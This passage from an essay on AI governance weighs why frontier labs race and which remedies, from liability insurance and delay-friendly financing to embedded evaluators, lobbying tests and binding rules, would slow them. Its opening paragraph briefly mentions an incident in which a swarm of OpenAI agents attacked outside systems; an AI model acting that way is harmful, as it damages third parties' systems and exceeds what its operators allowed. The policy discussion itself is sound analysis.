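When a belief makes speed look good, the remedy depends on the belief. Someone who thinks the danger is small needs evidence of danger. That evidence should be public, because a lab that learns privately how much it could lose in a disaster still can't expect its rival to slow down. Published reports from embedded evaluators would help. Amodei has asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, had been its own.

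Evidence of danger won't persuade somebody who fears the deaths that delay would cause, unless a delay would reduce the danger. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. For somebody who counts only living people, the case for a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction, so that is the right question to debate with them. Safety researchers can help settle it by showing how much they achieve in a year.

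Employees can act without persuading their companies' leaders. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic joined the call for pacing in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin lists the letter among the earlier calls that OpenAI's proposal builds on. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice and puts much less pressure on a company than the threat to leave that brought Altman back in 2023.

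Employees who refuse to work on a project can also stop it at their own company without stopping it elsewhere. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, and Palantir, a defence software company, later took over much of the work. To avoid this, researchers could promise to stop work on the next generation of models only if, say, two-thirds of the researchers at every leading lab made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop first, and no lab would gain by hiring researchers who had walked out of another.

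Recruitment gives employees some influence even without a strike. Amodei writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates say what Anthropic wants to hear. Recruitment is also a better way to spread safety practices than to slow companies down, since a company can copy an evaluation method and keep working at the same pace.

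### Making money more patient

Investors would have more reason to accept a delay if the company had to pay for the harm it caused. Liability would also help with a structural trap, because labs that expect to lose more in a disaster have less reason to race. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even if they have complied with every AI law.

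However, a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it. Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, recommends a mandate that encourages a few major developers to form a single specialised insurer for catastrophes, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The developers would then share one another's losses, which would give them a reason to check one another's safety. An insurer could inspect the labs and charge more for reckless training, basing its premiums on its own estimate of the danger rather than the founder's. But insurance can make a company careless, because somebody else pays for the damage, and it can't compensate anyone after a disaster with no survivors.

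Disclosure is a weaker intervention because investors who read about safety risks in a prospectus learn how their own money might suffer, which is only part of the harm. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk disclosures didn't prevent the largest share offering on record.

The duties of a benefit corporation are weak too, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce them. At a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

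Financing terms that allow for a delay would be more useful. Lenders and suppliers could agree to push back payments and targets whenever an independent auditor certified that a company had paused for safety. Anthropic owes about $41 billion a year under contracts it can't easily cancel, according to the estimates given earlier. Postponing half a year's payments by six months would cost its suppliers about $0.9 billion, at the 8.5% yield on its junior debt. Anthropic could afford to compensate them, and it would then find it easier to pause when its revenue was falling, which is when it would be most tempted to keep going.

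### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a company races because its rivals do, but its board blames the chief executive and dismisses him. His successor faces the same rivals and soon makes the same choices. The board has used up its authority, and the race may have gained a competitor, since founders who leave AI companies tend to start new ones or join others, as Musk and Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he was about to lead a new research group at Microsoft.

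An antitrust exemption does harm if it goes to companies that don't want to slow down. Labs that don't count a disaster as a loss have no reason to agree on safety but plenty of reason to agree on prices. At Anthropic's current revenue, a 10% price rise would bring in up to $6.7 billion more a year if no customers left, and customers would be less likely to leave if competitors raised prices too.

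Even a genuine pause benefits companies financially, since they save on training and can sell their existing models for longer. Shares in Meta and Alphabet rose in September when it seemed everyone might spend less. A regulator could therefore struggle to tell a safety pause from a cartel. Felstead's conditions would help, as would a ban on discussing prices and an outside inspector at every meeting.

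Persuading a lab's leader doesn't help if funding determines what the lab does. In the two-lab game, convincing the leader of the lab with the funding penalty that it would lose 300 rather than 100 in a disaster wouldn't change the lab's choice. Something like this may already have happened. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's September proposal. If those leaders mean what they say, repeating that the race is dangerous won't add much, and it would be better to persuade the people who can refuse them money or pass a law.

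Blaming a structural trap when the real cause is something else does less harm, at least when the remedy is a rule with penalties. If the real cause is a founder's ambition, the rule needs more inspection and a bigger penalty, but it still restrains him.

### Whether the companies would write the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he went ahead with Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf's best argument is about who pays the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking, and if the industry's funders match Anthropic's salaries, the evaluators aren't independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of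 the fraudulent energy company Enron. Amodei cites banking supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks only because the government requires it.

He is right about the danger, but it would be fairly cheap to fix. A hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, about 0.06% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. Governments could collect the money from all the labs, hire the evaluators themselves and bar them from joining a lab for a few years afterwards. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself also applies less well to the November essay, because Amodei now wants public agencies to be able to block models. But until a law is passed, evaluators work at Anthropic with the company's permission.

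Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, shares David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him. He thinks that regulating labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off.

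The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that regulation often has two kinds of supporters, whom he called Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists wanted bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because they then sold more illegal drink. The same law could serve both, so the fact that Anthropic would profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad or that Amodei is insincere. We have to judge the rule by what it does. A rule that applies only above a high capability threshold costs most start-ups nothing until they reach it. That answers much of the charge about small companies, but it doesn't help a start-up that hopes to catch the leaders.

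A rule can also favour one big lab over another. A 90-day wait for every new model keeps the leader about as far ahead as before, while a ceiling makes the leader wait for the others to catch up. Amodei's plan includes both a waiting period and, in its fifth principle, something that works like a ceiling. If Anthropic were ahead and its lobbyists pushed for the waiting period but not the ceiling, the charge of capture would be more convincing.

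Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, raise a different worry about approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model could pose, so companies might carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a stronger objection to tests than to waiting periods, which slow a company down even when the tests miss a danger.

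### Lobbying as evidence of motive

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of why they race than what their leaders write, because a law might bind them. A company that is trapped in the race should support a strong rule that applies to everyone. One that wants to win, or whose investors want growth, has reason to praise rules in general but weaken each bill.

By this test Anthropic's record is mixed. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, although it would have freed his own company from those laws too. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on transparency about AI risks. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October 2026. The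 draft would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe.

I think that bill counts for more than either essay, because it came a month after Amodei first called for pacing and would have made a binding speed limit harder to impose. But it is only one bill, and a company might back a weak bill because nothing better could pass. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

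OpenAI's record is mixed in a different way. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested limiting the yearly growth of AI capabilities, so Altman and Brockman didn't invent the idea to slow Anthropic down. But the next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on all the big developers at once, and said such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI too, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws.

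### What works under all four accounts

The table compares the main remedies, assuming that one cause explains most of the racing.

| Remedy | Structural trap | Ambition | Belief | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding common rule with inspection | Works | Works if penalties reach the founder | Works even on leaders who disagree with it | Works, and eases the pressure from investors |
| Antitrust exemption | Helps companies that want to slow down | Invites cheating or a cartel | Helps only if leaders see the danger | Invites a cartel |
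| Replacing the leader | Does little | Works while rivals are careful | Depends on the successor's convictions | Does little |
| Evidence and argument | Help only if every lab believes them | May convince a founder that he should be in charge | Work | Help if they reach investors |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Helps | Helps less | Helps, since the insurer sets the price | Works |

A binding common rule is the only measure that works under every explanation, but it would be hard to pass. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Some of them also want much stricter limits than Amodei does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause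 advanced AI development until there are comprehensive federal rules, whereas Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The chance of passing a rule also depends on why the companies race. If they are trapped, their lobbyists can be expected to help pass it. If their founders want to win or their investors want growth, the lobbyists will try to fill it with exceptions, and legislators could pass something like the October draft. So a common rule would work under all four accounts once passed, but it is much more likely to pass under the structural one.

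In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves about a quarter as much as a common rule. A campaign for a rule with less than about a one-in-four chance of passing would therefore achieve less on average than a single lab that certainly slowed down. Companies can do both, and leaders who say they are waiting for a law can't use its slim chances as a reason to do nothing.

Some useful steps don't need Congress. Labs can admit evaluators now, allow for safety delays in their next financing contracts, and let employees speak to outsiders about dangers without losing their shares. They could also publicly promise to stop a training run if two named rivals stopped theirs, which a lab in a stag hunt should want to do. Such a promise carries some legal risk, because American regulators have treated a public offer to stop competing on price as an invitation to collude. The Justice Department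 could make safety promises easier to offer with a short statement that it wouldn't treat them the same way, though this couldn't stop private lawsuits.
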